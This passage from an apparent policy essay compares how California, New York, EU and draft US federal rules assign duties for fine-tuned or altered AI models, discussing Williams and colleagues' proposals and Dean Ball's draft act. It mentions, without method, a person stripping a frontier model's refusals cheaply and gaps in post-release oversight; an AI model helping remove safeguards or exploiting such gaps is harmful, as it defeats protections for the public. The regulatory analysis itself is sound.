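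The altered frontier model is different because the original was large enough to fall under every rule. Each rule requires the original developer to act before release, but none clearly makes anyone responsible after release for the version with its refusals removed. SB 1047 came closest, since its test for whether a model could be released covered what derivatives could do.

EU law most clearly gives duties to both the base model's developer and the developer that fine-tunes it, but for Composer 2 those duties overlap little. Moonshot describes its training data and Cursor describes its own. Only Cursor has to assess systemic risk, unless the Commission designates Kimi K2.5 or its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 52 trillion tokens.

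Overlap is more burdensome when several governments regulate one developer. If someone used the altered frontier model in a catastrophic attack, the original developer might have to report it separately to California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline. The developer would first have to work out, in each place, whether the altered copy still counted as its model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace the state reports with a federal one, but a European developer selling in America would still have to report twice.

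Several duties also fall on developers who can't fully perform them. Original developers can't fully monitor downloaded copies of their models. Cursor controls Composer 2 and can test it, but it didn't choose the data behind Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot qualifies for the open-source exemption, it doesn't have to give Cursor the documentation that other providers must give companies using their models.

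The individual who altered the frontier model could easily write the basic report that SB 53 might require, since it would mostly contain contact details and a description. But the report would do little good, because the individual wouldn't have to disclose anything about the missing refusals beyond the model's intended uses.

### Who should have the duties?

Williams and colleagues compare ways to deal with the risks of modified models, focusing on the EU and the United Kingdom. Governments could regulate fine-tuning developers directly, make original developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, issue voluntary guidance, clarify how tort law applies, or combine these approaches.

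Direct duties on fine-tuning developers could range from registration to a full safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use). A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without going through the original developer. The main drawback is the number of people these duties would cover. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and there may not be enough experts to check so many safety cases. Williams and colleagues would therefore impose duties on fine-tuning developers only if the developers' changes raise risk to an unacceptable level and a duty would meaningfully reduce that risk.

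Placing duties on original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty, but find that many would be "impractical for open models". Applying each one to a model with downloadable weights shows why.

| Duty on the original developer | Can it work for downloadable weights? |
|---|---|
| Test what modifications could do | Yes, before release |
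| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Yes, before release |
| Share information with fine-tuning developers | Yes, by publishing it |
| Forbid risky modifications in the licence | On paper, but enforcement is hard |
| Monitor modifications and revoke access | Only on the developer's own service |
| Limit how far others can modify the model | No reliable method yet |
| Vet people before they can modify it | Not once copies circulate |

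Even closed developers might choose the wrong limits. One example in the list bans fine-tuning with more than 10% of the original compute unless the developer does extra checks. That would have stopped or delayed Cursor, which used about 300%, but it wouldn't have affected somebody removing refusals for $7. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

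Voluntary guidance requires no new legislation and lets a government test requirements before making them compulsory. It could advise fine-tuning developers to update the original documentation and assess a change they suspect has increased risk. Courts might also use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. But many fine-tuning developers have few resources to follow it.

Tort law can deal with dangers that nobody thought to write into a rule, and it applies only to harm that has happened. But victims know much less than developers about how a model works, which makes carelessness and causation hard to prove. Courts also develop the law slowly.

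Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and fine-tuning developers. Any rules for original developers should require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile investigate whether modified models are causing harm, and regulate some fine-tuning developers directly if the other measures aren't enough.

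For that last step they sketch a test with three questions:

1. Is the original model already regulated?
2. Did the fine-tuning developer knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the developer have another reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

If the original model isn't regulated, the test ends there. If it is, answering yes to either of the other questions would mean registering with a regulator and showing that the risk is still acceptable or that new safeguards control it. Heavy use of compute would be one sign of unacceptable risk, perhaps starting at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models.

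The sketch would fix the clearest gap in the table, because it covers the altered frontier model however little compute the individual used. But if the regulated models are those above 10^25 FLOP, Kimi K2.5 probably isn't one of them, so the sketch wouldn't cover Composer 2 even though Cursor roughly quadrupled the compute. A regulator would need a separate rule that counts total compute, as the EU has. The sketch also doesn't cover the distilled student if the start-up trained it from scratch instead of modifying an existing model.

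People who mean harm still wouldn't register, so the duty would mostly affect companies that openly sell or promote altered models. Williams and colleagues also suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. That would give open developers a reason to test for this and publish the results.

### Dean Ball's alternative

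The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball (2025), assigns responsibility much more simply. It makes anyone who fine-tunes a model "a developer of that fine-tuned model". The definition has no compute threshold and doesn't depend on who paid for the original training. Under it, Cursor is the developer of Composer 2, the individual is the developer of the altered frontier model, and the start-up is the developer of its student model because it directed the training.

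Being a developer brings few duties by itself. A company must publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 36 months. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States must also publish a specification of how the model should behave if minors may use their products. Developers of any size must publish one for a language model designed primarily for children. This would include a two-person company that fine-tuned an open model into a reading tutor for children. The individual with the altered frontier model would have no duties.

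The user threshold also favours open releases. It counts people who log in to the developer's own system or call its API, so someone who runs downloaded weights at home isn't a user. A company could have 50 million people using its open model on their own machines and still fall below the threshold.

Ball's definition is clearer than California's counting clause, and it avoids the EU's problem of deciding when a modification becomes a new model. But it is clearer partly because it attaches almost no duties to being a developer. The individual who removed the refusals is legally a developer but has no obligation to test, report or register. Under the sketch by Williams and colleagues, the same person would have to justify the change to a regulator.

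Under the draft, ordinary courts would still decide compensation, but they would have to consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. In the earlier example of the hospital attack, neither the company that published the weights nor the hobbyist who removed the refusals controlled the copy that the attacker ran. The control factor would therefore favour both of them, even though the hobbyist removed the safeguards on purpose. But Ball adds that control creates no presumption either way and leaves the burden of proof unchanged, so a court could still find the hobbyist negligent.
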